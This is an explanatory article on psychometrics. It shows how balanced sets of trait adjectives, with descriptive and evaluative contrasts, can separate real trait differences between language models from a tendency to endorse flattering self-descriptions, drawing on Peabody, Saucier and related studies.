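# Separating evaluative from descriptive content in trait measurement of language models

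## What a trait word describes and what it approves

The adjectives cautious, timid, bold and rash all concern how a person deals with risk. Cautious and timid people hold back, while bold and rash people go ahead. Cautious and bold are more or less compliments, whereas timid and rash are criticisms. Each word therefore combines *descriptive content*, the behaviour it refers to, with *evaluative content*, the approval or disapproval it carries. *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives* (Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody, 2001) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which calling a strawberry sweet describes it and calling it good evaluates it.

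Most personality words both describe behavior and evaluate it, and so do most personality tests. Psychologists have worked on this problem in people for decades. It now matters for large language models too, because researchers give them the same tests and report that one model is more conscientious or more agreeable than another. Such a finding may reflect how the models behave, or only how flattering a description of itself each model accepts.

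The four adjectives cross two descriptions with two evaluations:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back from risk | cautious | timid |
| Goes ahead despite risk | bold | rash |

Four words arranged like this form a *balanced set*, a device that dates back to the psychologist Dean Peabody's work in 1967. Words in the same column, such as cautious and bold, differ in description, while words in the same row, such as cautious and timid, differ in evaluation. The diagonal pairs, cautious with rash and bold with timid, differ in both, and a scale that runs between two such words is a *confounded scale*. A score near the cautious end of a scale from cautious to rash may mean that the person avoids risk, or that whoever did the rating prefers the nicer word.

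Description and evaluation can be separated only approximately. Saucier and colleagues call the difference between "cautious" and "bold" primarily descriptive, but some readers will hear one as more of a compliment than the other. How close the two words are in favorability is an empirical question.

Questionnaires use whole statements more often than single adjectives, and these statements also mix description with evaluation. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a large public-domain collection of questionnaire statements, has a Deliberateness scale that counts "Choose my words with care" and "Easily resist temptations" towards a high score, and "Make rash decisions" and "Rush into things" towards a low one. No statement at the deliberate end describes a person who dithers. None at the quick end praises decisiveness, and "Like to act on a whim" is among the mildest there. The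 same collection does include "Make decisions quickly", but on a different scale, where it counts towards Self-Sufficiency. Not every scale is so one-sided. The high end of Leadership includes both "See myself as a good leader" and "Find it easy to manipulate others".

### The terms of trait measurement

A *trait* is a fairly stable attribute on which individuals differ. Saucier (2007), in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, contrasts "Robin is diligent", which describes a trait, with "Robin is tired", which describes a passing state. Being human is also stable, but it isn't a trait because everyone shares it. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, read a language model's questionnaire scores as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standard prompts, without inferring human-like dispositions behind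 them. That reading is enough here, because one can ask whether two models differ in a tendency without deciding what inner life, if any, goes with it.

A *trait item* is a statement or adjective that a respondent judges as a description of someone, usually themselves. "Am always prepared" is an item for conscientiousness. In the IPIP's sample questionnaire, the respondent picks one of five answers, from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate".

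An item's *desirability* is a number that measures how strong its evaluative content is. Researchers typically ask several judges to rate how desirable the characteristic is in an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9, and take the mean. Suppose the means were 6.1 for "cautious", 6.3 for "bold" and 2.8 for "rash" (invented figures). "Cautious" would then match "bold" closely in desirability and "rash" very poorly.

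*Keying* is the direction in which an item counts toward a scale score. For conscientiousness, "Am always prepared" is forward-keyed, so agreement raises the score, and "Shirk my duties" is reverse-keyed, so agreement lowers it. Under IPIP scoring rules, "Very Accurate" earns 5 points on a forward-keyed item and 1 point on a reverse-keyed one, and the scale score is the sum of the item scores.

Reverse-keyed items are mainly used to offset *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with items whatever their content. Someone who agrees with both "Don't talk a lot" and "Am the life of the party" is probably acquiescing. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* takes one explanation from earlier psychological work, that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. A respondent who skips that effort agrees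 with everything. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* explains that these indiscriminate agreements roughly cancel when a scale contains items keyed both ways.

*Socially desirable responding* means answering in the direction that makes the respondent look good. An example is a job applicant who loses her keys every week but marks "Often forget to put things back in their proper place" as very inaccurate. Unlike someone who is acquiescing, she attends to the item's content, and *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* puts the two biases in separate classes for that reason. Reverse-keying therefore offers little protection against socially desirable responding, because an applicant who wants to look good reverses her answer when the item is reversed.

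Scores on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire can illustrate the difference between what a trait word describes and what it approves. The questionnaire has ten items for each of five traits, so each trait score runs from 10 to 50, and a respondent who always chooses the middle answer gets 30. This example uses three of the traits, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability (roughly, calmness).

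| Way of answering | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very Accurate" to every item | 34 | 34 | 18 |
| Always the answer that sounds better | near 50 | near 50 | near 50 |

Agreeing with items regardless of their content leaves the first two scores close to the middle but greatly lowers the emotional stability score, because eight of its ten items are reverse-keyed (for instance, "Get upset easily"). Choosing answers to win approval raises all three scores, because people praise the high end of each scale.

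A *factor* is a dimension that a statistical procedure extracts from many ratings when some of them rise and fall together. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outspoken and not shy or quiet, and factor analysis summarises this pattern as one factor, extraversion. The best-known set of factors is the Big Five, which consists of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and a fifth factor called intellect or openness to experience. A factor shows only that ratings move together, which can result from shared evaluation as well as shared behaviour. Saucier and colleagues remark that one might easily take the Big Five for "five ways of doing one thing", namely passing judgment on people, since each factor has a good end and a bad end.

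*Discriminant validity* is evidence against that sort of collapse. Baumgarten and Wetzel (2017) say a test has it when scores for different constructs are unrelated or correlate only slightly. If a tidiness scale and a kindness scale put a hundred people in almost the same order, at least one scale is measuring something other than the trait it is named for.

### Two ways to measure a model's traits

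The older and simpler method is to have the model fill in a questionnaire. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. Each request contains the questionnaire's original instructions, one item and the response scale, and asks for a single whole number. A program checks that the number is within the permitted range and treats anything else as a missing answer. The answers can then be scored as a person's would be.

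The prompt around a questionnaire item may leave open who is answering, or ask the model to answer as a typical human would. Okada and colleagues instead ask the model to respond as a written character with known trait levels, so they can check whether the questionnaire recovers those levels. A score therefore describes how a model answers under a particular instruction.

The other way starts from *contrastive prompts*, paired prompts that instruct a model to show opposite ends of a trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair for impoliteness. One prompt instructs the model to be impolite or harsh and not to soften its language, and the other to stay polite and respectful, even when it gives its true opinion. The model then answers the same questions under both prompts, and the questions do not mention the trait. A researcher can compare the answers, for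 example by having another model score each one for impoliteness from 0 to 100.

A researcher with access to the inside of the model can also compare its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each piece of text. The procedure is to average the activations over all the answers that show one end of the trait, do the same for the other end, and subtract:

trait direction = mean activations at end B − mean activations at end A

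The result is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the activations, that defines a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can then measure how far the activations behind a new text lie along that direction, or check whether the directions for two traits point the same way. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, build such directions for several hundred two-ended scales, such as cowardly–brave and joyful–miserable. They prefer activations to questionnaire answers because what a model writes does not always reflect its internal workings.

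Measuring a trait inside the model does not by itself remove evaluation. Cowardly and brave, much like timid and bold, differ in both the conduct they describe and the approval they express. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common and keeps every difference. If the brave answers are also more admirable, the vector for bravery will partly be a vector for admirableness. The impoliteness pair has the same defect. Pairing frank with tactful would still contrast directness with its opposite, and would come much closer to holding approval constant.

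Questionnaire scores from any two models are on the same scale, but activations are not, because each network has its own internal coordinates. Researchers who study trait directions therefore mostly examine whether two traits are distinct within one model.

### Three differences or one

The way language models are trained gives reason to expect evaluation to play a large role in them. A newly trained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Lu and colleagues describe *post-training* as then teaching it to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This training may include a reward signal based on human judgments of the model's answers. Across many situations and traits, such a signal rewards conduct that people approve of, so the model may learn to endorse whatever sounds good.

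It is less clear how that would carry over to a personality questionnaire. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt suspects that training on human feedback causes the favourable slant, but points out that nobody told the models in that training how to answer a personality survey. Okada and colleagues also think such a slant is unsurprising in systems that developers have tuned to be helpful and inoffensive. These are reasons to look for the effect, but measuring its size takes experiments.

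Suppose model A scores as more conscientious, more agreeable and calmer than model B, with 45 on each of the three IPIP scales to B's 35. A would get these scores if it answered every item one step nearer the favourable end than B did. In that case, the three scales would have measured one difference three times, not differences in three traits. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude more generally that a model's position on several questionnaires can reflect one common response tendency, so a gap in scores need not be a gap in the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure. This problem of discriminant validity matters in practice because researchers also use such questionnaires to audit models for safety and bias.

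Comparing the models on items of equal desirability can show whether the difference between them remains. If A is more cautious, it should lean further than B towards "cautious" over "bold", and also towards "timid" over "rash", even though "timid" is undesirable. If A merely answers more favourably, it will accept "cautious" and "bold" alike and reject "timid" and "rash" alike, so the gap between the models should close when the words in each comparison are equally desirable. Likewise, a model that is more conscientious in the descriptive sense should accept "rigid" a little more readily as well as "organized", and a more agreeable one should accept "gullible" as well as "trusting". For trait directions, the corresponding check is whether the direction from "bold" to "cautious" resembles the direction from "rash" to "timid".

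A difference that vanishes under this test may still be real. Model A may behave better than B in every respect that people care about, in which case its higher scores are accurate. Saucier and colleagues warn that taking desirability out of ratings of people removes substance along with style. Matching items for desirability can settle whether "more conscientious", "more agreeable" and "calmer" are separate findings about A or the same finding. It cannot distinguish a model that behaves well from one that only describes itself well, because that requires observing what the models do outside the questionnaire.

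## How a balanced set separates the two

Suppose a model rates how well each of the four words describes it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very well), and let c, t, b and r be its ratings of cautious, timid, bold and rash. The differences c − b and t − r each compare words of similar desirability, so both mostly reflect description. The *descriptive contrast* is the average of these two differences:

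D = (c + t − b − r) / 2

A positive D means that the model leans towards the words for holding back. The *evaluative contrast* averages c − t and b − r, the differences in which the conduct stays the same and the approval changes:

E = (c + b − t − r) / 2

A positive E means that the model accepts the kinder word more readily, whichever conduct it refers to.

Personality scales of the usual sort, as Saucier and colleagues point out, would treat cautious–rash and bold–timid as two independent traits. In terms of D and E, those scales are:

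c − r = D + E

b − t = E − D

Both scales confound evaluation with description. Favouring flattering words raises a model's "cautious minus rash" score exactly as much as favouring caution to the same degree. Favouring flattering words also raises the "bold minus timid" score, but favouring caution lowers it.

Researchers have chosen such scales on purpose. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) represented the common English trait words with 57 pairs of adjectives that were opposites in both description and evaluation. Bold–timid was the scale most closely related to their extraversion factor. Similar lists are now used with language models. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), which studies models that fill in missing words, lists "bold" as a positive extroversion word, "timid"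 as a negative one, and "cautious" as a positive character word. Any score that compares the positive extroversion list with the negative one will contain E as well as D.

A researcher who has collected both of the ordinary, confounded scales can still recover D and E, because D is half the difference between the scales and E is half their sum. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) describes a version without ratings, the "Sets of Four" of Borkenau and Ostendorf. The rater first chooses between relaxed and tense, then between energetic and lazy. Someone who picks relaxed and lazy, or tense and energetic, is answering by description. Picking relaxed and energetic, or tense and lazy, suggests an answer by evaluation.

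Peabody (1968), in *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, used 14 pairs of scales designed to separate evaluation from description. Filipinos and Chinese residents of the Philippines judged their own and other nationalities. The two groups tended to disagree in their evaluations of each other but agree about what each nationality was like. A single scale that mixed evaluation with description would have obscured this pattern.

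D and E contain the same information as the two ordinary scales, so the algebra does not prove that they are the more natural pair. One could argue instead that being careful and being daring are two kinds of goodness. Saucier and colleagues respond to a proposal with two evaluative dimensions by saying that these recombine into one evaluative dimension and one descriptive contrast. The case for D and E is practical. They are the scores to use when asking whether two models differ in caution or in how favourably they describe themselves.

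### Three models on one set

Here are invented ratings from three models. Some are fractions because each is an average over repeated runs.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious (c) | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| timid (t) | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| bold (b) | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| rash (r) | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| cautious minus rash | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| bold minus timid | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 1 |

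A scores 5 on cautious minus rash and B scores 2, so A looks considerably more cautious. A is also three points ahead on bold minus timid, so it looks considerably bolder too. Both gaps come from E, which is 4 for A and 1 for B, since D is 1 for both models.

Model C has the same cautious-minus-rash score as A, but it also rates itself 5 on "timid", which a model that simply rated itself favorably would be unlikely to do. C and B have the same E, and C's three-point lead over B is entirely in D, so the difference between them is descriptive.

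On a 1 to 7 scale, neither c − r nor b − t can exceed 6, so the sizes of D and E cannot add up to more than 6, and a large value of one forces the other to be small. A model that gives 7 to both compliments and 1 to both criticisms has an E of 6 and a D of 0, however cautious it is. When E is near its maximum, a small D is therefore weak evidence that the model has no descriptive lean. Making the model choose between cautious and bold, and then between timid and rash, would be more informative.

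The four ratings allow one more comparison:

c − t − b + r

This is (c − t) − (b − r), the advantage of the kinder word on the cautious side minus the advantage of the kinder word on the bold side. It is 0 for all three models above. A large positive value means the respondent accepts "cautious" and "rash" while rejecting "timid" and "bold". Someone who is careful with money and reckless on a motorcycle might honestly answer this way.

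A simpler explanation for a large remaining contrast is a problem with one word. If model A misunderstood "rash" and rated it 5 instead of 1, its D would fall from 1 to −1 and its E from 4 to 2, while the remaining contrast would rise from 0 to 4. A large contrast is therefore a reason to check the four ratings individually before interpreting D.

In a single set, E can also reflect how someone actually behaves. Pettersson (2023), in *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology*, notes that some people do act in a domineering way towards subordinates and submissively towards superiors. They could truthfully accept both unflattering words. The paper also describes similar quadruples that Allen Edwards used in the 1960s, including stingy, thrifty, generous and extravagant. It is much harder to imagine one style of behaviour that fits every such unflattering pair, so an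 E averaged over many sets is easier to interpret than an E from one.

### Agreement and reverse keying

A constant tendency to agree drops out of both contrasts. If a respondent adds the same amount a to every rating, then

D = ((c + a) + (t + a) − (b + a) − (r + a)) / 2 = (c + t − b − r) / 2

and the same happens in E, which also has two plus signs and two minus signs. Only the sum of the four ratings changes.

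The cancellation is exact only if the shifted ratings stay within the scale. If model A added 2 to every rating, "cautious" would need an 8, but the scale stops at 7, so D would drop from 1 to 0.5. Extreme responding, a habit of using the ends of the scale, does not cancel. A respondent who places every answer twice as far from the midpoint doubles both D and E.

Ordinary reverse keying also cancels the tendency to agree, but not the tendency to flatter oneself. Suppose calmness is scored as the rating for "I keep my cool" minus the rating for "I worry about things". Someone who wants to look good might add one point to the first rating and take one off the second, which raises the calmness score by two. This happens because the two items are opposites in desirability as well as in what they describe, just as "cautious" and "rash" are. More items of the same two kinds would make the score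 steadier but would not reduce the bias.

The set also needs a flattering item for worriers, such as "I take possible problems seriously", and an unflattering one for calm people, such as "I shrug off real dangers". A tendency to give flattering answers then raises agreement with one calm item and lowers it with the other. Leising and colleagues make the same distinction between scales that balance the presence of a characteristic against its absence and scales that balance positive against negative descriptions of it. They add that the second kind is feasible only as far as the language has equally positive and negative ways to describe the same thing.

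### Other ways to control for desirability

A balanced set needs four suitable words, but several other methods don't. One is to partial desirability out of each respondent's answers. For each respondent, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the ratings of all the items from the items' desirability, and keeps only how far each rating falls above or below the line. These differences have zero correlation with desirability within each respondent. Saucier and colleagues did this for every participant in samples that rated more than 400 adjectives.

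On a balanced set this agrees with D. Suppose cautious and bold each have a desirability of 6, and timid and rash each have 3. Model A's line passes through 5.5 for the favourable words and 1.5 for the unfavourable ones, which leaves +0.5 for cautious and timid and −0.5 for bold and rash. Model B's line is much flatter, but its remainders are the same, so D calculated from them is still 1 for both models.

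Suppose the models had rated only "cautious" and "rash". A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so nothing would remain of anyone's ratings, including those of model C, whose caution is real. Partialling works only if the items include enough unflattering words for the trait and flattering words for its opposite. The IPIP's one-sided Deliberateness scale comes close to the two-word case. The method also assumes that ratings rise in a straight line with desirability and that the judges' idea of what is desirable applies to the respondent.

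A correction with a similar name has a worse record. It adjusts trait scores for differences between respondents on a separate social desirability scale, which consists of statements too good to be true. If the adjustment removed bias, accuracy should improve. Leising and colleagues report that most attempts to demonstrate this failed, and that agreement between raters dropped in several studies. They cite McCrae and Costa's explanation that some people really do make a better impression than others, so the adjustment removes true differences. A comparison of five or six language models also has too few respondents to estimate the adjustment.

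Saucier and colleagues also standardise each participant's answers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which they call *ipsatizing*. This corrects for agreement and extreme responding, but it does not remove evaluation and can create a descriptive difference where there was none. After standardising the four ratings, model A's D is about 0.5 and model B's is about 1.4, although both started at 1. Model A rated complimentary adjectives much higher than uncomplimentary ones, so its answers were more spread out, and dividing by that larger spread gave it a smaller D. A long list of adjectives would give different numbers, but strong evaluation would still inflate the spread.

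Another option is to use only words that are neither praise nor blame. Respondents then have little to gain by shading their answers, so no correction is necessary. But this restricts the vocabulary, excluding all four words in the cautious–timid–bold–rash set. Neutral words also tend to mix traits. Saucier and colleagues note that blends of a favourable end of one Big Five factor with an unfavourable end of another, such as high agreeableness with low conscientiousness, usually come out fairly neutral. "Happy-go-lucky" is plausibly such a word, so a model that accepts it may be friendly, careless, or both.

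The same researchers found a way to keep evaluative words without giving each one an exact partner. They built eight lists of 8 to 14 adjectives and balanced the desirability of each list as a whole. One list runs from "thorough" and "efficient" down to "cold" and "unaffectionate". The lists' average desirability ranges from 5.04 to 5.27 on the 1 to 9 scale, where 5 is neutral. Ordinary Big Five adjective scales are likely to average between 6 and 8 at the favourable end and between 2 and 4 at the other. The six words that best marked one end of a dimension, including "orderly", "organized" and "punctual", were all desirable, so at an early stage the researchers had to drop "punctual" and add five others to lower the average.

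Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The properties and utility of less evaluative personality scales*, describe rephrasing individual items so that respondents find it less clear which answer would be desirable. For example, "Make rash decisions" might become "Decide quickly with little information", though the new sentence may no longer describe quite the same conduct. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, suggest using an item's popularity, measured by its average rating, as a rough guide to whether it needs rephrasing, because average ratings correlate moderately to strongly with desirability.

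Desirability-matched forced choice keeps the wording of the statements but asks the respondent to choose between two equally desirable ones about different traits, such as being organised and being kind. If flattery adds the same amount to both, it cannot affect the choice, and neither can a tendency to agree. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* used the same sixty statements as ratings and as forced-choice pairs, so the formats can be compared without a change of content. But anything else that raises both traits equally also disappears, so a model that is very organised and very kind may choose exactly as one that is neither. A simple count of choices therefore indicates which trait is stronger within a model, not which model has more of a given trait. Choosing between cautious and bold, and then between timid and rash, avoids that limitation because both choices concern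 the same trait.

The balanced set is useful for comparing models because it keeps evaluation as a score instead of only removing it. Partialling can do this too, if the researcher records the slope of each respondent's line. Neutral words, rewritten items and matched pairs are meant to leave no evaluation to measure, so a study that used only those methods could not detect any difference between A and B. Saucier and colleagues recommend adding an evaluative scale back in when researchers are interested in highly desirable or undesirable attributes.

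### When the balance is imperfect

Real words are rarely matched exactly. The consequences are easy to work out if a respondent's rating of a word rises by a fixed amount g for each point of the word's desirability. D then contains an error:

observed D = true D + g × m

where m is the average desirability of "cautious" and "timid" minus the average desirability of "bold" and "rash". If m is zero the error vanishes, and otherwise it is largest for the respondents who care most about sounding good.

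In an invented example, the desirability values are 6.1 for cautious, 3.8 for timid, 6.3 for bold and 2.8 for rash. The words for holding back average 4.95 and the words for going ahead average 4.55, so m is 0.4. The favourable words are on average 2.9 points more desirable than the unfavourable ones, so E is 2.9 × g. Two models each have a true D of 1, and their E values are those of A and B.

| | E | g | Error in D | Observed D |
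|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like model A | 4 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| Like model B | 1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1.14 |

The first model now appears 0.41 points more cautious, but the difference is spurious. Scored on cautious minus rash with the same desirability values, it would come out 3.4 points ahead because of evaluation. Even this rather sloppy set therefore removes about seven eighths of the spurious difference. Still, a gap of 0.4 in D should not count as a finding when the two models differ by 3 in E.

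The contrast c − t − b + r does not reliably detect this error. If "cautious" were 0.4 points more desirable than "bold", and "timid" 0.4 points more desirable than "rash", D would contain the same error but the contrast would be zero. Checking the desirability ratings directly is safer. With these values, one could also subtract 0.14 × E from each model's D, but this correction is only as accurate as the ratings it is based on.

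Using more sets reduces the error if their imbalances are unrelated. If ten sets were each off by about 0.4 in random directions, their average would be off by about 0.13. But if the people who chose the words consistently preferred flattering terms for restraint, the error would stay at about 0.4 however many sets they added.

Small amounts of evaluative content left in individual scales can also add up when an analysis combines several scales. Saucier and colleagues measured each participant's socially desirable responding as the correlation between the participant's answers and the desirability of the adjectives. None of their eight balanced lists correlated with this index by more than 0.15, but together the lists predicted it with a multiple correlation of 0.34. A program that distinguishes models by a profile of D scores could likewise use evaluative content, even if each score seemed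 free of it.

Some traits lack the words needed for a balanced set. According to *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), Peabody's 1967 study used only adjectives whose description and evaluation he could separate. The words he omitted included ones about achievement and affiliation, which the 1984 study had to add. "Incompetent" has no complimentary synonym, and "cruel" hardly has one. Balanced sets are therefore hardest to build for some of the traits people most want to know about in a language model, such as competence and kindness.

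## Studies of how people use trait adjectives

In his 1967 study, Dean Peabody asked people to infer one trait from another, such as whether a cautious man is more likely to be bold or timid. A judge who goes by approval will answer "bold", because "cautious" and "bold" are both compliments, while a judge who goes by conduct will answer "timid". Most trait words can't be used to tell the two judges apart, since both would, for example, infer "warm" from "kind". Balanced sets use words for which the two ways of judging lead to different answers.

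Saucier and colleagues recount that Peabody analysed many such sets, controlling for evaluation, and repeatedly found two descriptive dimensions. *Tight versus loose* concerns impulse control, with thrifty and stingy at one end and generous and extravagant at the other. *Assertive versus unassertive* has bold and rash at one end and cautious and timid at the other. People can be high on one dimension and low on the other. The judges in Peabody's Philippine study saw the Japanese as tight and assertive, but the Chinese residents of the Philippines as tight and unassertive.

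The choice of words partly determined this result. Peabody used only words whose descriptive and evaluative content could be separated, and he and Goldberg acknowledge that this favoured impulse control and assertiveness. The 1967 study therefore established that people infer traits by description, but it was weaker evidence that these are the two main ways in which people differ.

### The dispute of 1970

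Rosenberg and Olshan replied that evaluation dominates after all. Anderson and Sedikides summarise related work by Rosenberg's group, in which the most important dimension was evaluative and the second was dynamism (activity and power together). The evaluative dimension could also split into social and intellectual parts.

Felipe's 1970 results, as reported in *Implicit personality theory*, are less one-sided. People most often expected two traits to go together when the traits matched in both description and evaluation. When only one matched, description counted for more. For example, people expected a stingy person to be firm more often than overpermissive. "Firm" describes conduct similar to stinginess but is more favorable, while "overpermissive" is as unfavorable as "stingy" but describes opposite conduct. Evaluation counted for more than description when people had to make a quick,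 all-or-nothing judgment.

Peabody (1970), in *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception*, re-examined the evidence from both papers and drew three conclusions. Across many traits, evaluative and descriptive relations matter about equally. In judgments about a single trait, description matters more wherever the descriptive relation is strong. When people combine several traits into one impression, the descriptive effects grow. The relative importance of evaluation and description therefore depends on the words a study uses. Descriptive effects are most likely to appear with a list of balanced sets, whereas a list full of pairs like kind and warm can't show whether people rely on approval or conduct.

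### How the choice of words shapes the factors

*Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* tested whether the descriptive dimensions would still appear with a wider vocabulary. Ten undergraduates made inferences from 120 adjectives, 30 of them new, to 55 two-ended scales, 15 of them new. Factor analysis of the adjectives gave three larger descriptive dimensions. Factor analysis of the scales gave factors that mixed description with evaluation, but Peabody could rotate these into general evaluation plus the descriptive dimensions. Rotation turns the axes of a factor solution, which changes which mixtures of traits get a name but not the relations among the traits.

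Peabody then tried to represent common English trait words as a whole, whether or not they fit into balanced sets. He grouped 571 adjectives by meaning and chose the 57 pairs of opposites mentioned earlier to represent the groups. *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives* (Peabody, 1987) reports six factors from these scales, and the first three accounted for 70% of the total variance.

Peabody and Goldberg's comparison with older research shows how much the word list matters. Much of the early work on the Big Five used 35 variables that Raymond Cattell had chosen in the 1940s. Only two of these concerned impulse control and conscientiousness, whereas a list in proportion to the 57 scales would have had about seven. Six concerned emotional stability, where about two would have been proportionate. In eight analyses of Cattell's variables, conscientiousness accounted on average for 8% of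 the variance and emotional stability for 12%. With the more representative scales, in a sample that also included both liked and disliked people, conscientiousness accounted for 14% and emotional stability for 4%.

Cattell replaced ratings of intelligence with an intelligence test, and later researchers left the test out. The remaining variables produced a fifth factor that researchers named Culture. Peabody and Goldberg call that interpretation a historical accident. If a list of trait words covers both analytical and creative intelligence, the fifth factor is usually Intellect. If the list emphasises creative intelligence, the factor can be Openness to Experience.

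The factors also depend on who is being judged. Peabody and Goldberg asked 126 students at Swarthmore College to rate themselves, someone they liked, and one of the people they liked least. The percentages below are the share of variance in the ratings of others that each factor explained.

| People rated | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Intellect | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
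| Liked | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Not liked | 11 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Both together | 23 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Combining the two groups roughly doubled the agreeableness factor, although the ratings themselves were unchanged. The average correlation among 14 scales for warmth, kindness and similar qualities rose from .29 to .59. Their average correlation with the four emotional stability scales rose from .16 to .36, which made two fairly distinct traits harder to tell apart.

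Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) propose an algebraic model that would explain this, in which every judgment of a person contains some substance and some evaluation. The evaluative part depends on the item's tone combined with the judge's attitude to the person. If all the judges like the people they rate, attitude varies little, so the items' tone has little effect on how ratings differ between people. When some people are liked and others aren't, ratings on all the strongly evaluative items vary together. Likewise, if a group of language models differed greatly in how favourably they describe themselves, their traits would look less distinct than they do among models that describe themselves about equally favourably.

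Students didn't rate people they disliked lower on every trait. They were quite willing to call them "bold", for example, even though the word may be a compliment. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 was always the desirable end, disliked people averaged 4.1 for affiliation and liked people averaged 7.2, but disliked people scored slightly higher on assertiveness, 6.7 against 6.4.

### Traits that look independent

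Peabody and Goldberg used seven data sets. Four came from the Swarthmore students: their self-ratings, their ratings of people they liked, their ratings of people they disliked, and the liked and disliked ratings combined. The other three were self-ratings by 157 University of Oregon students and two sets of judgments about which words have similar meanings.

 Versions of agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion appeared in all seven sets and were generally the largest factors. Peabody and Goldberg rotated these three into one axis for general evaluation and two for description. An item's *loading* on an axis is, roughly, its correlation with that axis. These are the average loadings of four scales:

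| Scale | Evaluation | Tight (vs. loose) | Assertive (vs. unassertive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm–cold | .50 | −.50 | −.18 |
| Thorough–careless | .49 | .58 | −.07 |
| Cautious–rash | .32 | .61 | −.32 |
| Bold–timid | .17 | −.22 | .68 |

Warm–cold and thorough–careless are good markers of agreeableness and conscientiousness, which researchers usually treat as unrelated. One can estimate the correlation that these loadings imply by multiplying the two scales' loadings on each axis and adding the products:

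(.50 × .49) + (−.50 × .58) + (−.18 × −.07) ≈ −.03

The warmth and thoroughness scales look unrelated because two sizeable relations cancel. Shared evaluation contributes about +.25, since both traits are good. Description contributes about −.29, since warm people tend towards the loose end and thorough people towards the tight end. A correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that two scales are free of evaluation. If respondents differed more in how favourably they answer, these scales would correlate positively.

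The table also allows a check on the balanced set from cautious to rash. The descriptive contrast, which is half the difference between the set's two confounded scales, loads about .42 on tight, −.50 on assertive and only .08 on evaluation. It is nearly free of evaluation, though "holding back" combines self-control with a lack of assertiveness. The evaluative contrast is less pure, loading about .25 on evaluation, .20 on tight and .18 on assertive. Someone who is both self-controlled and assertive would therefore score well on it even without flattering ratings. These figures come from two-ended scales, so they are only a guide to ratings of four separate words, but they suggest that a single set measures description better than it measures evaluation.

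Factor analysts often hope for *simple structure*, in which each item loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others. This pattern would suggest that traits fall into natural clusters. Peabody and Goldberg used a rotation designed to find such clusters, but the items on the three large factors were still spread more like points on a circle. A researcher can create simple structure by discarding the items that fall between factors. Warren Norman's widely used list of 20 variables kept only the four purest markers of each Big Five factor, so later analyses of that list were almost bound to find the factors at those markers.

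Pettersson and Turkheimer (2010), in *Item selection, evaluation, and simple structure in personality data*, assessed how much simple structure there was in two sets of self-ratings, one using a relatively unselected list of trait words and the other a carefully constructed questionnaire. They compared the factor solutions for each set with solutions from data simulated to have either strong or weak simple structure. The unselected words showed little simple structure and the questionnaire a moderate amount. In both sets, much of the simple structure came from a strong dimension of positive versus negative evaluation.

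If most items on a questionnaire are clearly flattering or clearly unflattering, they will cluster at the two ends of the evaluative dimension, and a factor that runs through a cluster looks tidy. A tidy factor solution therefore doesn't guarantee that the questionnaire has separated several kinds of conduct.

### Two factors in English and German

Saucier and colleagues studied what remains when evaluation is removed from a large set of trait adjectives. They used 435 familiar English adjectives and 430 German ones, which separate research projects had selected for other purposes. In the American data, 320 college students described themselves, and 316 of them also described someone they knew well and liked, of the same sex and about the same age. The German participants were volunteers who answered newspaper announcements. After excluding people with many missing answers, the researchers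 had 393 self-ratings and 382 ratings by acquaintances.

Their main method was the partialling described earlier, with desirability values averaged from other groups of judges. They then factor-analysed the covariances of the remainders instead of their correlations, citing Rosenberg and Olshan among others for this choice. A strongly evaluative word may have little left after partialling. Covariances keep that remainder small, while correlations would scale it up to count as much as any other word's.

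To see how many factors were stable, Saucier and colleagues split the German adjectives into two halves and correlated the factor scores from each. With two factors the correlations were .96 and .96. With three they were still .93 or higher, but with four the weakest fell to .76. The third factor also differed between the languages, so only two recurred. The words that marked them, or the positions halfway between them, include these:

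| | English | German (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | confident, forceful, domineering | determined, combative, pretentious |
| Unassertive | meek, submissive, insecure | modest, tender-minded, anxious |
| Tight | orderly, economical, precise | self-disciplined, dutiful, stingy |
| Loose | happy-go-lucky, impulsive, disorganized | generous, playful, extravagant |

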